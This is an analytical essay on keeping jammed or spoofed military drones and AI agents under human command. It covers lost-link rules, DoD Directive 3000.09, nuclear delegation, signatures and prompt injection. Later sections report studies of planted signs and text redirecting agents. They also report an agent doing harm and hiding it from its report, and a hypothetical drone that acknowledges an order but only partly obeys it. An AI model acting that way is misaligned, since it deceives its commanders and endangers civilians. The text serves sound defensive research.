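Making the operator's transmitter 100 times more powerful would restore the balance at 10 km, but it would also help the enemy find and shell her. Frequency hopping is less conspicuous. The operator's and drone's radios switch channels together in a secret order, so an enemy who doesn't know the order has to spread the jammer's power across all the channels. With 100 channels, the noise in each falls by a factor of 100, which cancels the jammer's advantage at 1 km. When the drone has 100 metres to go, the noise is again more than 100 times too strong. Hopping also needs synchronised clocks, a shared key and a wide band of spectrum that friendly units may also want.

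A directional antenna on the drone can collect ten times more of the operator's signal from behind and ten times less of the noise from ahead, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by another factor of 100. The antenna adds weight and has to stay pointed at the operator as the drone turns. It also stops helping once the drone has flown past the jammer, because the noise then comes from the same direction as the commands.

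Radio jammers cannot block commands and video sent through a fibre-optic cable, a hair-thin fibre that the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. Russian units began to use such drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. But ten kilometres of fibre on its spool weighs a kilogram or more, so the drone can carry less explosive. The fibre can also snag on trees or snap, and it limits how far the drone can fly.

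Frequency hopping, antennas and cable are meant to keep the operator in contact with the weapon, while onboard autonomy lets it carry on without her. The mildest form is terminal guidance, in which the operator picks a target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Tan notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators normally gave up control only at the final dive. Terminal guidance requires an extra computer and camera, which cost money, and it can fail in fog or smoke. The bigger drawback is that the operator can't cancel the attack once the link is lost.

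Armed forces are likely to accept less control over AI systems so that the systems can keep operating when jamming blocks orders. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Companies that sell defence technology and AI supported that work and have an interest in the advice, but the war in Ukraine is also evidence for it. Daniels also warns that the technology is developing faster than testing, training and the rules on who has authority over it.

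### Evidence from Ukraine and Russia

Figures from the war in Ukraine show that drones fail very often, but they seldom separate jamming from other causes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They said Russian electronic warfare contributed to these losses, and counted roughly one major system for every ten kilometres of front. In February 2025 they reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Those failures include technical faults and pilots' mistakes as well as jamming.

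A drone unit's success rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in June 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the crew had cancelled before take-off.

The best-known estimate of what terminal guidance adds comes from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper of March 2025. She put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The improvement may be smaller, because Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary drones were getting through at about the same time. If the starting point was 40 per cent, guidance would roughly double the hit rate instead of multiplying it by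 five.

Estimates like these depend heavily on what developers and drone units tell researchers, and both have reasons to report success. There seems to be no published trial in which the same crews flew with and without the software against the same jamming. Manufacturers often announce quantities without results. In July 2025, the American company Auterion announced that it would send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year, which shows demand for the kits but not how often drones fitted with them hit their targets.

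Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its own target, which goes further than terminal guidance. Tan dates its deployment to February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us and reported that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. It also found a modem for the mobile phone network, so the drone may still use a link when one is available, even though it can work without one. This description comes from Russia's enemy, and neither side appears to have published a hit rate. CSIS nevertheless expects Russia to learn each time it uses such systems in combat.

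Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, used remotely controlled drones with an autonomous fallback. According to Tan, operators chose the final targets on Russian airfields by hand, but the quadcopters could adjust their course after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, but satellite images confirmed a much smaller number destroyed. Nobody has published how many drones needed the fallback.

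Many weapons avoid command jamming in a much cruder way, by flying to coordinates that their crews set before launch. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most Shaheds work this way and need no further orders, so defenders who can't shoot them down try to disrupt their navigation, including with false satellite signals.

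### Three lost-link rules and a school

A remotely commanded system that stops receiving its operator's signal is in a state called lost link. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it will then return, hold, go on to attack targets a person has already approved, or choose new targets within set limits.

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked in a wood, within range of a bridge that a supply column is crossing. A lieutenant approves an attack and releases a loitering munition. Two minutes later, a jammer cuts the link to the munition. The launcher then drives four kilometres into a village and parks beside a school full of children.

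Under the return-or-hold rule, the munition turns back or circles until the link returns or its battery runs out. The school is safe from it, but the launcher may fire on the column. The enemy also learns that a jammer stops every munition of this type, which gives them a cheap defence. A munition that flies home may lead the enemy to the people who launched it, so holding or landing somewhere harmless is sometimes better.

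Under the rule that allows the munition to continue, the result depends on exactly what the lieutenant approved. If she approved a set of coordinates, it hits an empty wood, but if she approved the launcher and the munition can follow it, it hits the launcher beside the school. That attack isn't automatically illegal. A commander could weigh the danger to the children against the rockets' threat to the column and decide either way, but nobody has made that decision here, because the lieutenant weighed only the risk of an explosion in a wood. To avoid this, her approval has to include the circumstances it depended on, for example by lapsing if the launcher moves more than 200 metres.

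If the munition can choose new targets, its limits might be an area of ten square kilometres, one hour, rocket launchers only, and nothing within 300 metres of a school. It would leave the launcher near the school alone and search for another. This rule protects the children better than simply approving the launcher would, provided that the school is on the munition's map. If the village has moved its classes into a warehouse that the map doesn't mark as a school, the munition may attack. It could also choose a decoy, or a lorry that looks like a launcher from above.

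| Lost-link rule | School is on the munition's map | School is missing from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Return or hold | No attack | No attack |
| Continue, with approval of the launcher wherever it goes | Attack beside the school | Attack beside the school |
| Continue, with approval that lapses if the launcher moves | No attack | No attack |
| Choose new targets within limits | Looks for a different launcher | May attack beside the school |

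How long the munition is out of contact matters as much as the rule. A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds and nearly 27 km in forty minutes. Terminal guidance, which continues without contact for the last ten seconds of a dive, therefore carries little of the risk in this example, but a munition that continues for forty minutes may be acting on an approval that no longer fits the situation.

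### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", these weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could still hold, return or continue.

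The Department of Defense's 2023 version, still the latest public one, drops that sentence. The corresponding paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.

Much of the old rule's effect survives indirectly. A drone designed to choose new targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption covers it. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this clarification one of the changes that matter (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Even under the old rule, senior officials could approve a system that fell outside it.

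Losing the sentence still matters because the old rule was about what a system would do, while the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is about what its makers intend. If a software fault made a drone pick a new target whenever its link dropped, the design would have broken the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 text, the drone would still be semi-autonomous because nobody intended the behaviour, and the fault would be one of many failures that designers must make acceptably rare.

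A general rule in the 2023 directive does apply to the munition in the village. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A jammed weapon can't get input, so it has to break off. Scharre points out that the 2012 version limited only the time, and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography. But a weapon can break off only if it detects that it has gone beyond its limits, and the munition cannot detect a school that is missing from its map.

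Another change affects who can intervene when a link fails. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected bases or platforms with people on them. As Scharre explains, this meant someone was close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons away from the base they defend, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. If jamming cuts the link to one of these weapons, there may be nobody nearby to switch it off.

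Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the removal of the word "control" from several passages, including one about losing control of a system to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official replied that the change was for technical accuracy. The new text does still require safeguards against interference. The group's complaint about secrecy is more serious when it comes to lost communication links. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Senior review now serves much of the purpose of the old rule, and outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

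### Mission command for a machine that is cut off

Armies already rely on mission command when a lieutenant's radio fails, so it seems a natural method for machines likely to be jammed. In the school example, the purpose was to protect the column. A planner with that purpose, and with information that the column had finished crossing, would have no reason to attack the launcher, but none of the lost-link rules would stop the attack for that reason.

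Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that human judgment belongs before the launch. He imagines an air battle without communications, in which a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches a missile with an AI seeker. Nobody can override the missile after launch, but Horowitz argues that the same is true of existing radar-guided missiles, which few people regard as out of control. He adds that the United States is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it could not count on communications.

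The comparison works for a missile on a short flight toward military aircraft, because much less can change during that flight than during an hour over a village. Horowitz partly accepts this. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he thinks an autonomous tank would need close oversight and a narrower mission because it could meet so many situations and targets.

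Mission command also depends on what the subordinate can notice and understand. The lieutenant can recognise children in a yard even if her map doesn't show a school, and she knows without being told that they matter. A munition that can recognise only rocket launchers can't use a broad statement of purpose, because it can't detect when that purpose would require something different. A capable planner might be able to use one, although there is still little evidence that AI systems can work from a commander's intent. The case for mission command is therefore strongest for planners with wide knowledge and a good view of the battlefield, and weak for the cheap munitions that jamming affects most.

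Human subordinates in mission command also try to restore contact. A machine could do the same by climbing above a hill, moving away from the jammer or relaying a question through another drone before it does anything irreversible. This takes time but requires no moral understanding.

### Advance control directives

A commander who won't be reachable can also write down her decisions beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a formal document called the advance control directive. It is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept if she became unable to choose.

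The document would come out of a long planning process. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and test the system in simulated missions. Simulations would slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people could examine each decision. They would speed up slow ones, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, so that people would not lose interest. The resulting directive would record, among other things:

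- what the system can do, and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions the commander authorises, with their limits
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, and what to do about a damaged machine
- the records the system must keep

While out of contact, the machine would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive and act within its limits. It would hand over its records when communications returned. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that explains why and shows who is accountable for it. She does not argue that any particular weapon is justified. She starts with easier cases, such as robots that search collapsed tunnels for trapped miners.

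The directive's main benefit is that a commander can make difficult choices calmly and with advice, instead of in a few seconds under fire. The process also exposes choices she might otherwise miss, such as Devitt's example of whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. If she leaves that question out, she has still allowed the vessel to sail past. The directive supports her responsibility only if she was well informed, so a contractor who hid a weakness in the system would undermine her consent, as a doctor does by misleading a patient.

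Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and real decisions seldom match the ones patients imagined. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This argument works for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but it is less convincing for a munition over a village, where the difficulty comes from the surroundings and restricting the machine does not make them simpler.

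The medical comparison also overlooks that the machine has to interpret its directive alone. When a patient can't speak, a relative and a doctor read her directive at the bedside and can see if her condition isn't the one she had in mind.

These directives are also in some tension with mission command. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised decision paths. Yet she cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. An advance control directive is the same general kind of plan. Including the commander's goals helps only if the machine can use them when none of the planned scenarios fits.

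### Orders that nobody can revoke

A commander can't withdraw a directive while the machine is out of reach, however carefully she wrote it. In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders never to surrender. He was loyal and understood his order, and he followed it for 29 years. After the war ended he dismissed leaflets announcing the peace as enemy tricks and kept fighting, and many islanders died as a result. He stopped in March 1974, when his former commanding officer flew to the island and cancelled the order in person.

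Even a small chance that the commander will change her mind adds up over hours of silence. Suppose that each hour brings a 2 per cent chance of an event that would make her cancel the attack, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of friendly troops. The chance that she still wants the attack is 98 per cent after one hour, 82 per cent after ten hours and 38 per cent after two days.

She can write some of these events into the order as grounds for stopping, provided the machine can observe them. It may recognise friendly vehicles, but it can't detect a ceasefire that two governments signed an hour ago.

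An expiry time is more dependable, because the machine needs only a clock. But an enemy who can jam for longer than the expiry time can cancel every attack. A sensible compromise is to let different permissions expire at different times. Permission to use force might lapse after ten minutes, while permission to watch, navigate and come home continues. The lapse has to happen without an exchange of messages, because no exchange over a jammed link can guarantee that both sides know the plan has changed.

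A short recall message is also much harder to jam than a full control link. Suppose the control link carries 10,000 bits a second, and the noise at the drone is 100 times stronger than the signal. If the operator sends a simple recall code at 10 bits a second with the same power and bandwidth, each bit gets 1,000 times as much energy, which is enough to overcome the jammer with a factor of ten to spare. She can't steer the drone at that speed, but she may be able to stop the attack. A strong enough jammer would still block the recall, and the drone would need a way to check that the message was genuine, because the enemy could send a fake one. Still, a small receiver is a modest expense for restoring the order the commander is most likely to need.

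### Nuclear delegation

States with nuclear weapons faced the same problem decades before AI, because an attack might kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces. They wanted to be able to retaliate anyway, so that nobody would gain by striking the leadership first. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him.

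Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that Britain's government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letters remain secret, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. By most accounts, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgment and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

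These options are similar to the lost-link rules for drones. An instruction not to retaliate is like holding, and one to retaliate is like continuing with an approved attack. The letter is also an advance control directive for a human crew. A prime minister can replace it while the government survives, but by the time the crew opens it, nobody is left who can replace it.

The Soviet Union automated more of the process with Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described how it operated. In a crisis, the leadership would first switch the system on. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch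 command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, sometimes called the Dead Hand, but by Yarynich's account they rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

A good argument for Perimeter was that it let a leader wait when a warning of attack was uncertain. He might otherwise launch at once for fear of losing the chance, but if he trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death, he could first find out whether the warning was false. Delegation can therefore make an early mistake less likely, but it can also make a later one harder to correct.

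The design also guarded against jamming. Authority passed to the bunker only if communications were lost, the leadership had activated the system, and sensors had detected explosions. The same precaution makes sense for a munition. If losing its link were enough to let it choose its own targets, an enemy could decide when that happened by jamming the link.

Both the British and the Soviet arrangements leave the last step to people who could notice that something was wrong and refuse. The American Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, but Horowitz notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep one for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

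## When orders or surroundings are spoofed

A spoofed drone accepts a false signal or order as real and may carry on with no sign of trouble, whereas a jammed drone can at least detect that something is wrong because it has lost contact with its operator.

Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone to guard the ridge above a bridge while a supply column crosses. An enemy can deceive the drone about its location, its commander's orders or what is in front of it, or can plant text for it to read. These deceptions break different conditions that an order depends on. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it, helps against some of these deceptions much more than others.

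| What the enemy falsifies | Example | Condition that fails | What authentication can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The drone guards the wrong ridge | Carrying out the order | Signed navigation signals help, but signed orders don't |
| The order | A forged message sends the drone home | Authority and recognition | A great deal, as long as the keys are safe |
| What the sensors see | A plywood launcher draws the drone's fire | Understanding the order or carrying it out | Little, because most objects carry no signature |
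| Text or data that an AI agent reads | A planted report closes the bridge | Recognition if the agent obeys the text, understanding or execution if it believes a false fact | It can stop outsiders' text from counting as orders, but can't make a report true |

### A false position

A drone that navigates by satellite works out its position from radio signals, so an enemy who counterfeits those signals can move it without giving it an order. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how their University of Texas team did this in June 2012 at the White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a drone about five feet long and similar to those police forces use. Its autopilot was holding a hover about 60 feet up, while a safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control. From a hilltop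 620 metres away, the team transmitted false signals that made the drone's software calculate that it was rising. The autopilot was still trying to follow its unchanged order to hover, so it made the drone descend to compensate.

The drone had an altimeter and ignored the satellite receiver's reading of its height, but its software used the receiver's reading of vertical speed, which was enough to mislead it. A second sensor therefore protects a drone only if the software lets its readings override those of the first. The test is limited evidence about war, because military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit. Shepard and colleagues also found that making a drone crash is much easier than steering it precisely, because precise steering requires the attacker to know where the drone really is.

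Six months earlier, Iran had captured an RQ-170, an American surveillance drone, with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its communications, which made it fly home on autopilot, and then sent false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Shepard and colleagues consider the Iranian account highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted signals. But they mention a conjecture that could explain it, that the drone may have fallen back on civilian signals when Iran jammed the military ones.

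Even if the story is false, the combination of jamming and spoofing it describes is a real danger. Jamming triggers the lost-link rule, and spoofing then changes where the drone goes when it follows that rule. Returning home is a safe default only if the drone knows where it is. Geographic limits also depend on accurate positioning. A munition that must stay within ten square kilometres checks its estimated position against that limit, so spoofing can take it outside the area without it detecting a violation.

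Satellite operators can digitally sign their navigation signals, and Europe's Galileo system began offering this as an operational service in 2025. A signature doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late, so receivers need other checks too, such as whether a signal is suspiciously strong or comes from the wrong direction. Shepard and colleagues warn that no defence is foolproof, and recommend that drones switch to a mode that doesn't need satellites when they detect spoofing. Russia's V2U drone reportedly has such a mode already, because it can navigate by camera.

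### False orders to people

People obeyed forged orders long before machines could. On 16 October 1906, a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform and ordered some soldiers in Berlin to follow him. He took about ten of them by train to Köpenick, occupied the town hall, arrested the mayor and left with the town's cash. The police caught him ten days later.

The soldiers received Voigt's orders on time, understood them, accepted them and carried them out. They did not recognise that he had no authority to give them, because they went by his uniform. The mayor had stronger evidence than the soldiers did that Voigt was a real captain, because the men arresting the mayor were real soldiers. A chain of command can pass on a forged order in this way, and each genuine member who obeys it makes it more convincing to the next.

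On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, with a head that didn't match the body, and there seems to be no record of a unit surrendering because of it. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one denying it.

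A better fake would fool anyone who relied on Zelensky's face and voice, but Ukrainian soldiers had other protections. They had reason to expect a forgery, and a real order to surrender would have come through their commanders. Zelensky could also deny the fake order, although a platoon without a working link would not have seen him do so.

### How a digital signature works

Armies have long used passwords and code books to check orders, but an enemy who captures the code book can use it to give orders as well. A digital signature separates the ability to check an order from the ability to issue one:

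1. Before the operation, headquarters generates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and installs the public key in every drone.
2. When the commander issues an order, her software reduces it to a short string of digits called a hash. Changing a single letter of the order gives a completely different hash.
3. The software uses the private key and the hash to compute a signature, which it sends with the order.
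4. The drone computes the hash of the order it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If an enemy changes "hold until nine" to "hold until five", the hash changes and the check fails. A captured drone contains only the public key, which can't be used to sign anything. The order has to include a sequence number, its date and the unit it is for, or the enemy could reuse a genuine order.

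The signed-message solution to the Byzantine generals problem assumes that nobody can forge a signature. In war, somebody may steal the commander's private key, and drones then can't tell the thief's orders from the commander's. Headquarters can cancel the key, but a competent thief will jam the cancellation. Keys that expire after a day limit the damage, but a drone that stays out of contact for longer can then accept no orders. If orders require two officers' signatures, a thief needs both their keys.

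An enemy with malicious software inside headquarters may be able to send a false order without stealing a signing key. If the software changes the coordinates after the commander approves them but before her computer signs them, the drone receives a validly signed order that she never gave. An officer who has been removed from his post can also keep issuing orders with valid signatures until somebody cancels his key. Signatures don't protect against tampering with the drone's own model during training.

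*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to Brazil's armed forces. In this design, AI agents accept commands only from authenticated sources in the chain of command, and the system logs every command. Information from less trusted sources can't change how agents treat the trusted ones, and a person must approve anything that would affect a weapon. The design is still only a proposal. Its logs wouldn't stop an order signed with a stolen key, but they would help investigators identify the key.

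### A genuine order in false surroundings

At Balaclava, Lord Lucan misread a genuine order because he couldn't see the guns it referred to. An enemy can cause the same kind of mistake on purpose. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes it this way: "The command is authentic; the interpretation is manipulated."

Decoys are the oldest way to spoof surroundings. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The Russian crews presumably had genuine orders to destroy rocket launchers, so cryptographically signing those orders would have made no difference.

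In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight AI drones are watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the drones treat the target as real. The commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, but the third, which has gathered more evidence from the false source, acknowledges the order and then moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the supposed target. The deception now affects the drone's acceptance of orders as well as its understanding, because the drone has apparent evidence that its commander is mistaken.

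Sahoo's remedy is for each drone to record the source of each belief. Once the commander knows that a feed is false, the system can discard everything a drone inferred from it and rebuild the picture from sources she trusts. The design is sensible, but the scenario illustrates it without testing it. The method also depends on someone discovering which source is false.

An enemy may be able to worsen a machine's decisions just by giving it conflicting reports, without getting it to accept a particular one. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, added such reports from apparently credible sources. When 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1. Models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the conflict. Human officers would also decide worse with such reports,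 so the drop doesn't show that machines are easier to confuse. But ignoring the conflict is a serious fault, because a subordinate ought to report it.

Some parts of the surroundings can carry digital signatures. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital version of its emblem, backed by certificates that others can check. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Wiese recommend such certificates because an AI agent defending a military network might learn by trial and error that attackers leave Red Cross systems alone, and then disguise its network as one of them. They argue that this would break the law of war even if no human intended it, and even if the only thing deceived was another AI.

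Such a certificate could help a munition identify a hospital, but treating a building without one as a legitimate target would be dangerous. A clinic that opened yesterday in a school gym, or one whose transmitter has lost power, has the same legal protection as a hospital with a working certificate.

### Text that an AI agent reads

An agent built on a language model receives its orders as text and also reads reports, web pages, captured documents and road signs. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in such material to redirect the agent. Even if the sensors work and the agent reads every word correctly, it may mistake the planted text for orders from its commander. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) calls this a problem of "semantic authority". A robot has to know both what a text means and what that text is allowed to change.

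Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether misleading signs in view of a robot's camera could change its behaviour. In simulation, the signs succeeded up to 95.5 per cent of the time against a drone system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against a drone choosing where to land. In one landing test without a sign, the drone always picked a clear roof over one covered in debris. It chose the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign marking it as safe.

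The researchers also tested whether printed signs could mislead a small robot car that should stop for an obstacle. With GPT-4o choosing the action, the signs raised the share of wrong decisions to go ahead from about 4 per cent to more than 87 per cent. In one case the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the car went ahead because the sign suggested it was safe. Simple signs often failed, and the researchers had to search for versions that worked. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the kind of weakness than of how often current systems would fail.

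Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can solve this, because it requires a closed group of trusted people and a robot on a public street has to respond to strangers. The objection is weaker for an army, since a chain of command is a closed group. A military drone can refuse any order its commanders haven't signed, but it can't safely ignore all other text, because it would then miss warnings that civilians are present. In March 2022, for example, people sheltering in a theatre in Mariupol had painted the Russian word for "children" on the ground outside in letters large enough to read from the air, and Russian forces bombed the building anyway.

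It would be better for a military AI to treat text it reads in its surroundings as evidence that can stop an attack but can't start one. An enemy would then paint a word like "hospital" beside a rocket launcher to protect it, so somebody would have to look more closely before firing.

#### How often agents obey planted text

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition involving software agents, not robots, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 AI models through planted text. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real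 attacker's.

The attacks also had to be hidden from the user, so the agent had to do something harmful and then give a final answer with no sign of it. This undermines the case for relying on reports back up the chain of command, because a commander may receive an ordinary-looking report from an agent that an enemy has redirected. The commander needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent doesn't write.

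Mixing models from different makers may help less than it seems. Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, and the success rate against each was between 44 and 81 per cent. A method that works against the strongest model in a force could also work against many of the others.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports that safeguards outside the model cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from about 31 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

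These results are encouraging, but an enemy in wartime can keep trying. VentureBeat also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, where an enemy would plant them.

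Training agents on more attacks doesn't reliably protect them from prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that such training left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

#### False facts and shared models

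Models that refuse false orders may still accept false information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as maintenance notes and safety sheets, into standard forms. They planted override instructions or false information in the documents or in the request. A Claude Sonnet model never followed the override instructions, but it accepted the false information in 45 per cent of trials. GPT-4o followed the override instructions in 30 per cent of trials and accepted the false information in 100 per cent. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like normal work, because users often tell a model that a number in a document is wrong.

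An enemy can misdirect a column without forging an order or causing anyone to disobey one. If the enemy plants a report that a bridge can no longer bear lorries, a capable planner may send the column to a ford the enemy has chosen. Signing reports would show which unit sent them, but not whether they are accurate, since an honest scout can be mistaken. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources. That works only if the sources are independent, since three reports based on one planted document are no more reliable than one.

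An attack on one robot can also affect the rest of its team. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, simulated kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini. In the standard design, a single request gave the model every robot's observations, and the model returned an action for each robot. Text planted in one robot's input could change what its teammates did. Giving each robot its own request reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The experiment used only five runs for each type of attack, so its exact rates mean little, but any drone swarm that shared a planner in this way would have the same weakness.

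Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that isolate untrusted text from the part of the system that decides what to do. For example, one model could read captured documents and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the number of vehicles and their location. The planner that assigns missions would receive only the form. An instruction hidden in a document would have no field to go in, but a false vehicle count would still reach the planner.

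### The always/never dilemma

Any check on orders can let a forgery through or block a genuine order. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this as the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when authorised and never to work otherwise. Many measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve.

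Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, for example, stop a thief or a rogue crew from using a weapon, but they also stop a loyal crew that hasn't received the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force had dealt with this by keeping the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the dilemma for ordinary orders. Suppose a drone unit receives 1,000 orders, 10 of them forged, and a check stops 95 per cent of the forgeries but also 2 per cent of the genuine orders. On average, it lets through 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 forgeries and blocks 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 genuine orders. About two thirds of the orders it stops are genuine, so soldiers will soon be tempted to override the check.

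A tighter check might stop 99 per cent of forgeries but 6 per cent of genuine orders. Whether to adopt it depends on how much worse it is to obey a forgery than to lose a real order. If losing a real order costs 1 unit, the total costs are:

| Check | Forgeries obeyed | Genuine orders blocked | Total cost if a forgery costs 10 | Total cost if a forgery costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
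| Original | 0.5 | 19.8 | 24.8 | 519.8 |
| Tighter | 0.1 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 159.4 |

The tighter check prevents 0.4 forgeries but blocks 39.6 more genuine orders, so it is worth having only if a forgery does more than 39.6/0.4 = 99 times as much harm as a blocked order. The original check is better for orders that move supplies, where a forgery might waste a morning, while the tighter one is better for orders to bomb a building in a town. If a forgery does no more harm than a blocked order, as could be the case when the order is to shoot down a missile about to hit a ship, the unit does best with no check at all.

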